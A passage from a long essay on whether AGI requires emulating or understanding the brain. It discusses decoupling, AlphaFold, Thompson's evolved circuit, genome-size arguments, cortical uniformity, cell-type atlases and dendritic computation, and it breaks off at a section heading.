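where x stands for the signals it receives and z for everything else about its physical state. The part is decoupled if z, over its normal range, changes y by less than some tolerance ε. In that case a much simpler function g(x) can replace f. Hanson allows for exceptions, such as a circuit that makes good use of random noise, but considers them rare.

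The best-known evidence in Hanson's post is the cochlear implant, an artificial ear that 200,000 people already had. The implants stimulate the hearing nerve through at most about two dozen electrodes, while a healthy ear has about 3,500 inner hair cells, yet many users can follow speech. Hanson also noted that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Hanson wanted emulations that could replace workers, and thought they would be good enough even if they worked only as well as a slightly drugged brain.

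Lee answered that this was a different claim, because finding the brain's signals and working out what each part does with them requires a fair amount of the understanding that scanning was supposed to make unnecessary. Hanson responded that people need only a decent model of each type of cell, and could then connect the models without knowing how the whole brain works. This would save a great deal of effort if cells are the right units to model.

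Lee also considered ears a poor example. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electricity, and they built the cochlear implant from that knowledge, not by scanning an ear and converting it to software. Nobody has a comparable account of what the brain does. Lee is right, and this weakens the example as a defense of emulation. It is a better example for AGI, because once engineers knew what the ear did, they could replace much of its function without copying its cells.

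The evidence from drugs is weaker than Hanson suggests. Neurotransmitters carry signals, so the effects of a drug that disturbs them show how much error the signals can tolerate, not whether the rest of the cell's chemistry can be ignored. The evidence does count somewhat against the comparison with weather, because if every small error in a neuron grew into a large one, caffeine would stop people from thinking clearly.

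A commenter on Lee's post made another useful point against the comparison. Two copies of a brain, given the same inputs for a year, might end up in different states and both still work well. A weather forecast has to put the storm in the right place, but an AGI doesn't have to think the same thoughts as any particular person.

### What AlphaFold did to the protein example

Lee offered proteins as a better example than weather. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists knew the components and most of the relevant chemistry, but still found it extremely hard to calculate the shape from the chain. Lee wrote that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to calculate the shape of an arbitrary chain "within our lifetimes", because researchers believed the general problem was NP-hard. In the worst cases of an NP-hard problem, the computing time of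 every known method grows enormously as the problem gets bigger. Lee concluded that a perfect scan of a brain and a good model of the neuron might similarly be of no practical use.

Nine years later, in a blind contest, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. By 2022 the company and its partners had released predictions for about 200 million proteins. AlphaFold is a neural network that learned from well over 100,000 shapes biologists had measured, and it predicts a protein's shape without simulating how the chain folds. It compares each new chain with related ones in other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein.

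Lee's prediction was therefore wrong for most of the proteins that biologists care about. AlphaFold predicts their structures without solving the NP-hard problem. Commenters had told Lee in 2011 that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and that cells don't solve those either. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and many proteins have regions with no fixed shape to predict.

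The episode weakens Lee's argument but doesn't confirm Hanson's. Hanson had agreed with Lee that protein folding, like weather, lacks decoupling, since it doesn't process signals, yet a learned shortcut worked anyway. The episode doesn't refute Lee's more general point that knowing all the parts of a system doesn't guarantee an efficient way to calculate what it will do. But someone who only wants the result may be able to skip the calculation if there are enough examples to learn from.

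### An evolved circuit that did not shield its signals

The economist Bryan Caplan accused Hanson of mistaking a metaphor for a fact. Hanson replied in *Theories vs. Metaphors* that brains literally process signals. One commenter accepted this but noted that brains also have other functions, and that evolution can only reach designs by a path from existing ones. The brain's signal processing might therefore contain impurities that it cannot work without.

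An experiment with a computer chip shows how this can happen. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can change by loading a new string of bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson allowed no clock and no outside components. Many people thought the task couldn't be done with just 100 cells that each respond within a few billionths of a second, around a hundred thousand times faster than the waves.

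Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, loaded each one onto the real chip and scored the resulting circuit. The best strings left the most offspring, with some mixing and mutation. After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the circuit worked perfectly.

Thompson then fixed the outputs of cells at a constant value to find which ones the circuit could do without. Only 32 cells mattered. Several of these had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. For most of the unconnected cells the effect was small, such as a stray pulse or a short delay. But fixing the output of one, which had two working connections passing through it, badly disrupted the circuit even though that output went nowhere. Thompson suspected that the cells were affecting their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

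Engineers who later probed the circuit worked out most of how it worked. The unconnected cells lay next to wires where tiny delays mattered, and seemed to fine-tune those delays. The engineers never fully explained how the circuit measured time. It was completely inactive while the input was high, but within 200 billionths of a second of the input going low, its output correctly reflected how long the input had been high. Their best guess was that some stray part of the chip slowly gained or lost charge. The circuit didn't work in simulation or when they rebuilt it from separate components.

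The evolved circuit also worked less well on other chips of the same model. Chips that are supposed to be identical differ slightly in their delays and in how they store charge, and evolution had tuned the circuit to one of them. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded the same simple oscillator onto four newer chips of one model and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz.

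This circuit is a hard case for Hanson. It was selected only for good signal processing, yet its signals depended on physical details that any designer would have tried to suppress. Those details also helped it work with so few cells. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has used the term "mortal computation" for programs tied to one particular piece of hardware in this way. Such programs can be very efficient, but they are lost when the hardware fails.

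Hanson can reply that Thompson's circuit evolved in one corner of one chip, at roughly one temperature, so selection didn't penalise it for relying on those conditions. In *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley describe a follow-up in which Thompson continued the evolution on five chips under different conditions. Some robustness evolved in four cases out of five. Brains have always had to work in bodies that differ from one another, grow, fall ill and age, so their evolution was more like the follow-up than the original experiment.

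But this would only lead evolution to protect a brain's signals from things that vary. Mammals keep their brains within a few degrees of the same temperature, so their neurons could come to depend on that temperature without any disadvantage. Anyone copying a brain would have to discover every such dependency. But an engineer could tell two tones apart with a clock and a counter, without knowing how Thompson's chip did it.

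### Obscure mechanisms with simple jobs

*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (Byrnes, 2020) uses Thompson's circuit as its first example. Byrnes doubts that anyone will soon fully understand even a worm's nervous system, because a neuron probably has dozens of side effects besides its main output, and evolution may have found a use for any of them. For instance, a dendrite acts as a spring when pulled.

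Byrnes doesn't think this makes AGI hard, because a circuit's useful behaviour can still be simple, as with the lobster's rhythm. He argues that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. If a circuit helps an animal survive, some regularity must explain why, and people can write their own code to exploit it.

Byrnes guesses that brains rely on glia for computation only because glia happened to be there. An evolved circuit might likewise end up using its own circuit board as a vibrating part, and protein A came to depend on protein B in much the same way. These similarities don't show that the guess is right.

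Two of the essay's other illustrations come from mathematics, and mathematicians have since settled both. One is the busy beaver function, Σ(n), the largest number of 1s that a very simple computer with n internal states can write on a blank tape before it stops. Nobody knew Σ(5) in 2020, but an online collaboration proved in 2024 that it is 4,098. The other is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a pattern in the zeros of a particular function. Mathematicians had checked the pattern in trillions of cases but could not explain it. The hypothesis was proved, with AI, in November 2026.

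Neither result weakens the argument much. Byrnes used the examples to show that a simple system can behave regularly for reasons that are extremely hard to find. He already assumed that the Riemann pattern had an explanation, and the pattern took 167 years to prove. The standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle the busy beaver number Σ(n) for every n, and they already fail for some n below 800. The Riemann proof gives some reason to think that AI will help people explain brain circuits sooner than Byrnes expected. That would make detailed neuroscience easier, but no more necessary for AGI.

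A more serious worry is that a regularity can exist without people being able to write code for it. Faces have regularities, but nobody managed to write down good rules for recognising them. Programmers succeeded by writing a learning procedure that found the rules itself, and the resulting network can be as hard to read as a brain. Byrnes's argument works best if it is about the learning procedure. This is close to Byrnes's view of the cortex as a fairly uniform machine for learning to predict its inputs and choose rewarding actions. On this view, any trick the cortex uses must somehow help with that.

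Byrnes exempts the brainstem and hypothalamus because they have no single job of this kind. An instinct survived if it did slightly more good than harm across all the situations our ancestors met, so the wiring itself may be the simplest description of what it computes. In the comments, Byrnes adds that understanding our social instincts is probably unnecessary for building AGI but would be very helpful for building one with good motives. If Kokotajlo is right that most of the brain's complexity serves to steer behaviour, much of what is hardest to explain about the brain may have little to do with how intelligent we are.

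### Whether function can be lifted out of living material

Hanson and Byrnes both assume that a brain's function is distinct from its material. Philosophers call a version of this multiple realizability, the idea that systems made of very different materials can have the same mental states. For example, an octopus can presumably be hungry, although its nervous system is very unlike ours. Hilary Putnam popularized the idea in the 1960s.

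The philosopher Rosa Cao challenges this idea in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Cao replies that a causal role limits which materials can fill it. Besides receiving and sending spikes, a real neuron responds to temperature, exchanges molecules with its neighbours, draws on the blood supply and changes its own structure. The more of this we include in its role, the fewer materials could fill it, until an artificial neuron would have to be made of something very like a neuron. A looser description of the role would let silicon qualify, but we would then need a reason to think that this description captures what matters.

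For intelligence there is such a reason, because the ability in question and the tolerance ε determine how loose the description can be. An artificial part is good enough if it keeps the score within ε, whatever else it fails to do. Functionalists have a much harder time answering Cao about consciousness, because it has no agreed score.

The standard defence of machine consciousness faces the same difficulty. David Chalmers imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person would still behave normally and insist that nothing had changed, and Chalmers finds it implausible that their experience could be fading. But if Cao is right, no chip could respond exactly as a neuron does, so the thought experiment may describe something impossible. A defender can reply that the chips need to match only the responses that affect behaviour. That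 may well be true, but it assumes that the other responses don't affect experience, which is the point in dispute.

The philosopher of neuroscience Mazviita Chirimuuta raises a different objection in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). She argues that scientists describe brains as computers because brains are too complicated to study without drastic simplification. The description's usefulness doesn't prove that the brain really computes and that its biological details are incidental. Chirimuuta therefore thinks it is a mistake to infer from such models that a computer could be conscious. Her argument also applies to Hanson's confidence that brains are literally signal processors. It is a weaker objection to AGI, because engineers can build something useful from a model that leaves out most of the truth about brains, just as the Wrights built an airplane using tables of air pressure that left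 out most of the truth about birds.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is the most explicit about separating consciousness from intelligence. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that a brain, unlike a computer, has no clean line between the program and the machine that runs it. But Seth treats intelligence as a matter of what a system does, and accepts that it could increase without any consciousness appearing. The material might therefore matter for consciousness but not for intelligence. Seth suspects that consciousness is like a storm, which doesn't make anything wet when it is simulated. A simulated calculation, however, is still a calculation, and a proof or a working program is just as good whoever or whatever produced it.

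Anyone who holds that intelligence itself depends on living tissue would have to explain why machines with no metabolism can already write software and help prove mathematical theorems. They would need to name an ability that such machines cannot acquire, and say what living tissue contributes to it.

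## Arguments from the size of the genome and the uniformity of cortex

The inherited part of a brain's design has to fit inside a fertilised egg, however intricate the adult brain is. Most of that part is in the genome, an organism's full set of DNA, which is surprisingly small.

### The arithmetic

The human genome is about 3.1 billion base pairs long. Each position holds one of four letters, which is 2 bits of information, so the total is at most

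3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 775 megabytes.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this capacity with a complete list of the brain's connections. With 10¹¹ neurons to choose from, it takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits to name the target of one synapse. For 10¹⁴ synapses, the list comes to

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold. Most connections are short, so this overstates the problem a little. But if every neuron chose its targets from only the 10,000 nearest cells, each synapse would still take about 13 bits and the list would be 200,000 times too long. *Lost in translation* uses an even lower estimate of one bit per synapse, and the genome still falls short by a factor of about 16,000.

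The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has about 91,000 entries, and its genome can hold 200 million bits. Its wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next. The human genome is only about thirty times longer, which is too short to list the connections in a human brain. It must instead contain rules for growing connections, and chance and experience must determine the rest. These rules can be very short, and one as simple as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size.

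The figure of 775 megabytes is an upper limit, and the actual amount of design could be far lower. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times longer than ours, but its brain is presumably not 40 times more complicated.

Short rules may still be hard to discover or take a lot of computation to run. Zador gives the example of a rule to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, which takes one sentence to write down but an enormous amount of computing to carry out.

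### Kurzweil and Myers

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argues from the genome that the brain's design is simple enough to work out within decades. Much of the genome is repetitive, so a computer can compress it. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil put the compressed size at 30 to 100 million bytes. In 2010 he used a figure of 50 million bytes, assigned half to the brain, and converted that 25 million into about a million lines of code. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he remarks that a similar amount, 23 million bytes, is less than Microsoft Word.

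In the scathing *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist P. Z. Myers argues that the genome is the data and development is the program. A brain grows through interactions among billions of cells, each responding to its neighbours and its history, and nobody can work out those interactions from the DNA. RHEB, a protein active in the brain, is only 184 amino acids long, which Myers reckons would come to about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. But its function depends on how it interacts with several other proteins, which biologists had to discover by experiment. Myers correctly predicted that in 2020 no computer would be able to describe all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence, though AlphaFold could by then predict many proteins' shapes.

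Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and had mentioned the genome only to rebut the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that the two men therefore agreed on the point that had caused most of the controversy, and that Kurzweil's forecast that people would understand the brain's "basic functions" is vague enough for him to claim at almost any time that it had come true.

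They still disagreed about whether a small genome implies a simple brain. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, compares Kurzweil's argument to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that all the software people run on it must be simple too. Information enters a developing brain from elsewhere, so the size of the genome puts no limit on the complexity of the result. We can write this as

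adult brain = D(genome, chemistry, experience, chance)

where D stands for development. Myers is right about the adult brain, but Kurzweil's claim was about its design, and two of the other inputs need no designer. An engineer can supply chance with a random number generator and experience with training data. When Myers objects that every pyramidal neuron (the commonest type of neuron in the cortex) is as unique as a snowflake, and that the genome doesn't specify the differences, this actually helps Kurzweil. If the differences aren't inherited, some process creates them in each new brain, and an engineer needs only a process that works as well.

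Chemistry is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's argument. A gene can be short because it only has to list a protein's amino acids, and physics determines how the protein folds. A programmer would have to write code for whatever the chemistry contributes, or find a substitute. On the other hand, many of the genome's instructions are for growing and feeding living tissue, which a computer doesn't need. The code could therefore be longer or shorter than 25 million bytes, and we can't tell which from the size of the genome. But that size does make it very unlikely that intelligence requires trillions of separately designed parts.

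### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that Kurzweil was wrong to predict that AI would overtake people by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that faster hardware isn't enough without the right software. They thought all three ways to get that software would take too long: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch.

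Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more complicated the next level of explanation becomes, so progress slows just when Kurzweil expects it to accelerate. They thought this would hold back AI research as well as neuroscience. Copying a brain from a scan wouldn't avoid the problem, because the scan is of little use unless researchers know how the scanned parts behave.

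Kurzweil used the genome argument again in his published reply to Allen and Greaves, who had described the brain as a collection of structures that evolution shaped individually, each for its own purpose. He answered that if this were true of every circuit, the design would need far more information than the genome contains. He concluded that the brain must get its trillions of connections by repeating a much smaller number of patterns.

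This is a good argument against an endless series of ever more complicated levels, but it doesn't show that people will reach the bottom quickly. Researchers have spent decades studying even the lobster's tiny stomach circuit. AI Impacts also fairly criticizes Allen and Greaves for having no measure of how far either field had to go or how fast it was moving. Without one, they couldn't conclude that progress would miss a particular date, even if it was slow. Their forecast also depended on all three routes being slow, and AI has since gone much further by the third route than they expected.

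### How much skill a genome can hold

Zador, a neuroscientist, accepts that the genome can't list the brain's connections, but he thinks the genome's wiring rules provide most of what animals can do. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Animals have little time to learn these skills by any method.

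Kokotajlo pointed out that inborn skills also spare an animal a long and dangerous childhood. Learning is worth the delay only if it improves adult performance, for example because the location of food changes from one generation to the next.

Zador therefore suggests that training an artificial network takes the place of both evolution and individual learning, which would partly explain why networks need so many more examples than children do. But this explanation is limited, because a child can inherit the results of evolution only through the genome's 775 megabytes.

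Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and he and his colleagues have tested whether useful skills can pass through one. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used two artificial networks, a large one that does a task and a small one that stands in for the genome. In their first experiment, the large network had to recognise handwritten digits and had 636,010 adjustable numbers, mostly connection weights. Each of its units had a ten-bit label. The small network took the labels of two units and output the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair of units produced the large network's weights.

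The training went round in a loop:

1. Train the large network on the digits for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it can.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's approximation, and start again.

After 500 rounds, a small network with 1,973 adjustable numbers (a 322-fold compression) could produce a large network that recognised 94 per cent of new digits before any training of its own. Random weights give 10 per cent, and full training about 98 per cent. With 613 numbers (a 1,038-fold compression), the large network still got 79 per cent right. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the skill depended on which units were connected and not just on having weights of about the right sizes.

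The method also worked on harder tasks, to varying degrees. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a network compressed 92-fold scored 76 per cent before training, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained one. On the video game BeamRider, performance was nearly perfect from the start even at about 3,500-fold compression. In a simulation of a running animal, the main results used only 4.9-fold compression. Animals controlled by the compressed networks ran normally, whereas those whose networks started from random weights often ended up sliding on their backs or chins.

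These results make Zador's view of animals more plausible, because they show that a short set of wiring rules can contain a working skill. But a human brain would need hundreds of times more compression. The method also differs from evolution because it copies what the large network has learned back into its "genome", and animals can't pass on what they learn this way.

Shuvaev and colleagues had also hoped that compression would pick out general features and so help with new tasks, but the results were mixed. A network that inherited weights for recognising digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. In transfer from photographs to house numbers, the compressed weights helped as much as the originals, and they helped more when only the first two layers were transferred. On the photographs, the inherited weights gave the network a better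 starting point but did not make it learn faster from there.

A colt's survival depends on its starting point, but an engineer who can wait may not care about it, since the random networks caught up. Zador concludes that only a machine structured much like a brain could match the particular set of abilities that people call general intelligence, just as a plane can't dive into the water to catch a fish the way some birds do. His experiments don't support that conclusion. It also looked stronger in 2019, when he could write that artificial networks were no match for a four-year-old at language and reasoning.

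### Does the whole cortex run one procedure?

The obvious way for a genome to save space is to reuse the same design. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that the cortex is built this way. Its areas look broadly alike under a microscope, with similar types of cell in similar layers, and he suggested that they all perform the same basic operation. One area would process vision and another hearing because they receive different inputs and send their outputs to different places.

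The best-known test used ferrets, which are born with very immature brains. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets, damaging some of the areas that nerve fibres from the eye normally reach and removing the normal input to the part of the thalamus that relays sound to the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into this part of the thalamus, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eye instead of the ear. As the animals matured, cells in their auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, and formed a map of the visual field.

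In 2000 the same laboratory reported that the ferrets could use this pathway to see. The researchers rewired one side of each ferret's brain, then used the normal side to train the animal to go to one place when it saw a light and another when it heard a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets went to the place they had learned for light. They could also distinguish patterns of stripes, though not stripes as fine as a normal ferret can see.

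So at least one area of cortex can take on another's job when it gets the other's input. The poorer eyesight suggests that the areas are not identical, although the unusual set of fibres that the rewired pathway carried from the eye may also have contributed. Vision and hearing also have a lot in common, and the experiment didn't test whether either area could learn to plan a route or hold a conversation.

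Steve Byrnes thinks Mountcastle was basically right. Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, compares the differences between cortical areas to the settings of a single learning algorithm, such as how fast it learns and how its parts connect. One of his arguments is that older kinds of cortex, with about three layers, blend gradually into the six-layered kind. If the two ran unrelated algorithms, it would be hard to see how the stages in between could do anything useful. A commenter objected that areas also develop differently and that nobody believes in literal uniformity. Byrnes agreed, and quoted Jeff Hawkins, one of the idea's best-known advocates, as saying that Mountcastle knew about the variations.

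Researchers still disagree about how much the variations between cortical areas matter. A common procedure would greatly help efforts to build AGI, because someone who understood one patch of cortex well would be most of the way to understanding the rest. It may not be the only procedure that works, since birds manage some impressive thinking with forebrains built quite differently.

### Where the cell types are

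Researchers can also catalogue brain cells by measuring which genes are active in each one and grouping cells with similar patterns. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published an atlas of the adult human brain based on more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in three donors' brains. They identified 461 clusters of cells and divided these into 3,313 subclusters. The neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain, which include the brainstem, were especially diverse.

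That was not what everyone had expected. The neuroscientist Richard Masland once estimated that the cortex alone might contain 1,000 types of cell. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review the atlases of the mouse brain and find the greatest variety in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep regions. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types with modest local changes. Chen and Macosko describe the pattern as

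number of types ∝ (number of neurons)ᵃ

with *a* below 1 for this second group of regions and above 1 for the deep ones. In other words, a cortical region with twice as many neurons has fewer than twice as many types, while a deep region with twice as many neurons has more than twice as many.

They interpret this as a division of labour. Regions that learn grow by adding copies of the same parts, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network without changing its code. Regions that control inborn behaviour need special parts for each job. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order and at a safe point in the breathing cycle, which is too dangerous for an animal to learn by trial and error.

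The pattern fits Mountcastle's idea, but it is indirect evidence. Two neurons with the same active genes can have different connections and so do different things, and two with different active genes may do the same job. Chen and Macosko also thank Byrnes for inspiring the interpretation and helping with the writing, so it isn't independent of him.

### Learning from scratch

In Byrnes's version of the idea, more than 90 per cent of the human brain, by volume, learns from scratch. He includes the cortex and striatum, which make up about 80 per cent, and the cerebellum, which adds about 10. He claims that these parts are useless to the animal until they have learned something, just as a memory is useless until something is stored in it. The hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth.

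The cortex is still not a blank slate, because the genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning. Some changes in the brain also aren't learning from scratch. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes an animal more aggressive the more fights it has won, which is closer to updating a counter than to a network learning a language.

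As evidence, Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's eye, head or limb movements and only gradually takes over during the first year and beyond. He also points to granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. If the entire genome did nothing but wire up these cells, it would have about an eighth of a bit for each one, so the exact mixture is probably random. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells. Any part of the brain that receives a random mixture has to learn what it means before using it.

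Many psychologists disagree, including Steven Pinker and others who think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Zador mentions that monkeys with no experience of faces prefer them the first time they see any. The commenter on Byrnes's post raised an even more direct problem. When researchers keep an animal's eyes closed from birth, cells in its visual cortex still respond to lines at particular angles. Edges have been around for as long as eyes, so evolution may well have given the cortex a head start in detecting them.

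Byrnes can answer that the preference for faces might come from the brainstem, which has its own visual circuits, and that the cortex might learn before birth from waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina. Both answers are reasonable, but if he can always attribute a newborn's abilities to the brainstem or to learning in the womb, it is hard to find an observation that would count against the hypothesis. He says most of his confidence comes from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain, which is difficult for anyone else to check.

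The argument with the commenter ended in more agreement than it began with. The commenter still thought that real brains need their inherited head start, because an animal has too much to learn and too little time, but doubted that what evolution had put into the cortex was strictly necessary for a program that does the same things.

If Byrnes is right, researchers who want to build a brain-like AGI need to understand how the cortex learns, and can ignore most of what an adult cortex has learned. That is a much smaller job than understanding an adult cortex, just as the procedure for training an artificial network is far simpler than the trained network. Byrnes still thinks it could take five years or a hundred.

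### Motives and ability

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that learn the Learning Subsystem. He calls the rest the Steering Subsystem because he thinks its main role is to determine what the animal wants. Chen and Macosko illustrate the difference with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Its reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and all its skill came from learning how to get that reward. An animal needs a much longer list of rewards and penalties, covering things like thirst, pain and loneliness. Researchers have made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous by stimulating particular groups of cells in these deep regions. Stimulating similar regions in human patients has produced despair, shame and, in one case, extreme generosity.

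The most varied circuits seem to be the ones that set motives, which gives some anatomical support to Kokotajlo's suggestion that much of the brain's complexity serves motives rather than ability. Chen and Macosko also argue that our ancestors became more intelligent mostly by adding more of the same cortex. Zador similarly argues that modern humans appeared too recently for our reasoning to depend on many new evolutionary inventions.

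But motives can affect ability. A baby who ignored faces and voices would have a much harder time learning to talk, so an inborn interest in people may be part of how the cortex acquires language. If evolution gave different parts of the cortex their own cost functions, as Asterisk suggests, these would have the same effect. An engineer can replace some of this guidance by choosing what a machine learns from. For example, a language model doesn't need an inborn interest in voices if its training data is already full of language.

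The inherited detail could matter more for an AGI's goals than for its abilities. Chen and Macosko suggest that AI systems are hard to align with human intentions partly because they lack anything like the brain's many opposing drives. They may be right, but evolution selected those drives because they helped our ancestors leave descendants, and a faithful copy would include our aggression as well as our compassion.

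## Experiments on how complex a single neuron is

If the human cortex grew mostly by adding copies of the same kinds of cell, as Chen and Macosko argue, it matters a lot how much one of those cells can compute. A real neuron might compute as much as a whole network of point neurons, the simple units in most artificial networks. An engineer could use such a network in place of each real neuron, so this wouldn't make complicated neurons necessary for AGI, but it could greatly change how large a computer the engineer needs.

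### What dendrites add

Neuroscientists once thought of dendrites as passive cables. On this view, each input gets weaker as it spreads towards the cell body, which adds up the inputs. A point neuron model describes such a cell fairly well, since a distant synapse can be represented by a smaller weight.

But dendrites also produce their own spikes. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reviews these spikes in pyramidal neurons. Many of them depend on the NMDA receptor, a channel at excitatory synapses. A magnesium ion blocks the channel even after the neurotransmitter glutamate has arrived, and leaves only if the voltage in that stretch of dendrite is already raised, usually because neighbouring synapses are active too. Current then flows in, raises the voltage further and unblocks more receptors. The resulting spike lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and spreads only about 0.03 millimetres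 along the branch.

The dendrite therefore responds much more strongly to several inputs close together than to the same number scattered across the cell. A point neuron with equal weights gives the same output in both cases. Dendrites also produce sodium spikes, which end within milliseconds and often stay local, and calcium spikes, which can make the cell fire a burst.

In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported recordings from human neurons in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. These were among the first electrical recordings from human cortical dendrites (Fişek and Häusser, 2020, *Are Human Dendrites Different?*). Some of the dendrites produced a calcium spike when the input was moderate but a weaker one when it was stronger. Such a dendrite can respond to input from pathway X or pathway Y, but not to both at once (Shapira, Aizenbud and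 colleagues, 2025, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*). Logicians call this operation exclusive or.

A point neuron can't do this. Suppose it fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, where each x is 1 if that pathway is active and 0 if it isn't. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

- With no input, it stays silent: b ≤ 0.
- With X alone, it fires: w₁ + b > 0.
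- With Y alone, it fires: w₂ + b > 0.
- With both, it stays silent: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the conditions for X alone and Y alone gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero, which contradicts the condition for X and Y together. The earliest artificial networks had this limitation, and *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* describes how people overcame it by adding layers.

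The evidence doesn't show a human neuron using exclusive or in a living brain. Gidon and colleagues recorded the spikes in tissue, but they demonstrated the logical operation through computational analysis, according to *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials*. The operation is also very cheap to replace. Three ordinary artificial units can compute

output = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

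which is 1 when exactly one input is active and 0 otherwise. The human dendrite is clearly not a point neuron, but three point neurons can do the same job.

### Training a network to copy a neuron

One logical operation shows little about what a neuron does with thousands of inputs. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) proposes a broader measure of a neuron's complexity, based on how large an artificial network must be to predict everything the neuron does. A network trained to do this is a surrogate model, a simpler model that reproduces the input-output behavior of a more detailed one.

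They first tried the method on the integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook model that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and spikes when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit copied it almost perfectly, as it should if the method works.

Beniaguev and colleagues mainly tried to reproduce the behavior of a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The simulation divides the branching dendrites into small compartments and calculates the currents through a dozen kinds of ion channel. They sent it random patterns of input spikes, then trained networks to predict whether the cell would spike in each millisecond. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer failed. A temporally convolutional network, which slides the same learned filters along the record of recent inputs, succeeded when it had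 seven layers with 128 filters each. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers are needed.

Success here meant an AUC (area under the curve) of about 0.991. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell spiked than to a randomly chosen millisecond in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

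Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell and left the rest unchanged, including its branches and calcium channels. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units now did as well as the deeper network had on the full cell, with an AUC of 0.9913. So NMDA receptors were the main reason a deep network had been needed. But four hidden units were enough to copy a single branch with nine NMDA synapses, so the difficulty seems to come from having many such branches in one cell.

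Beniaguev and colleagues argue that cortical networks are deeper than they look. But they also point out that only the first layer of the seven-layer network they use to imitate a neuron corresponds to synapses, which can learn. The other layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. The network therefore has much less freedom to learn than an ordinary deep network of the same size, in which training can change every layer. This makes its size weak evidence that the brain is vastly larger than a count of its neurons suggests.

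They also describe the size of their network as an upper bound, because training might have missed a smaller network that worked and they had tried only two kinds of architecture. They published their data so that others could look for something simpler.

### A copy a thousand times smaller

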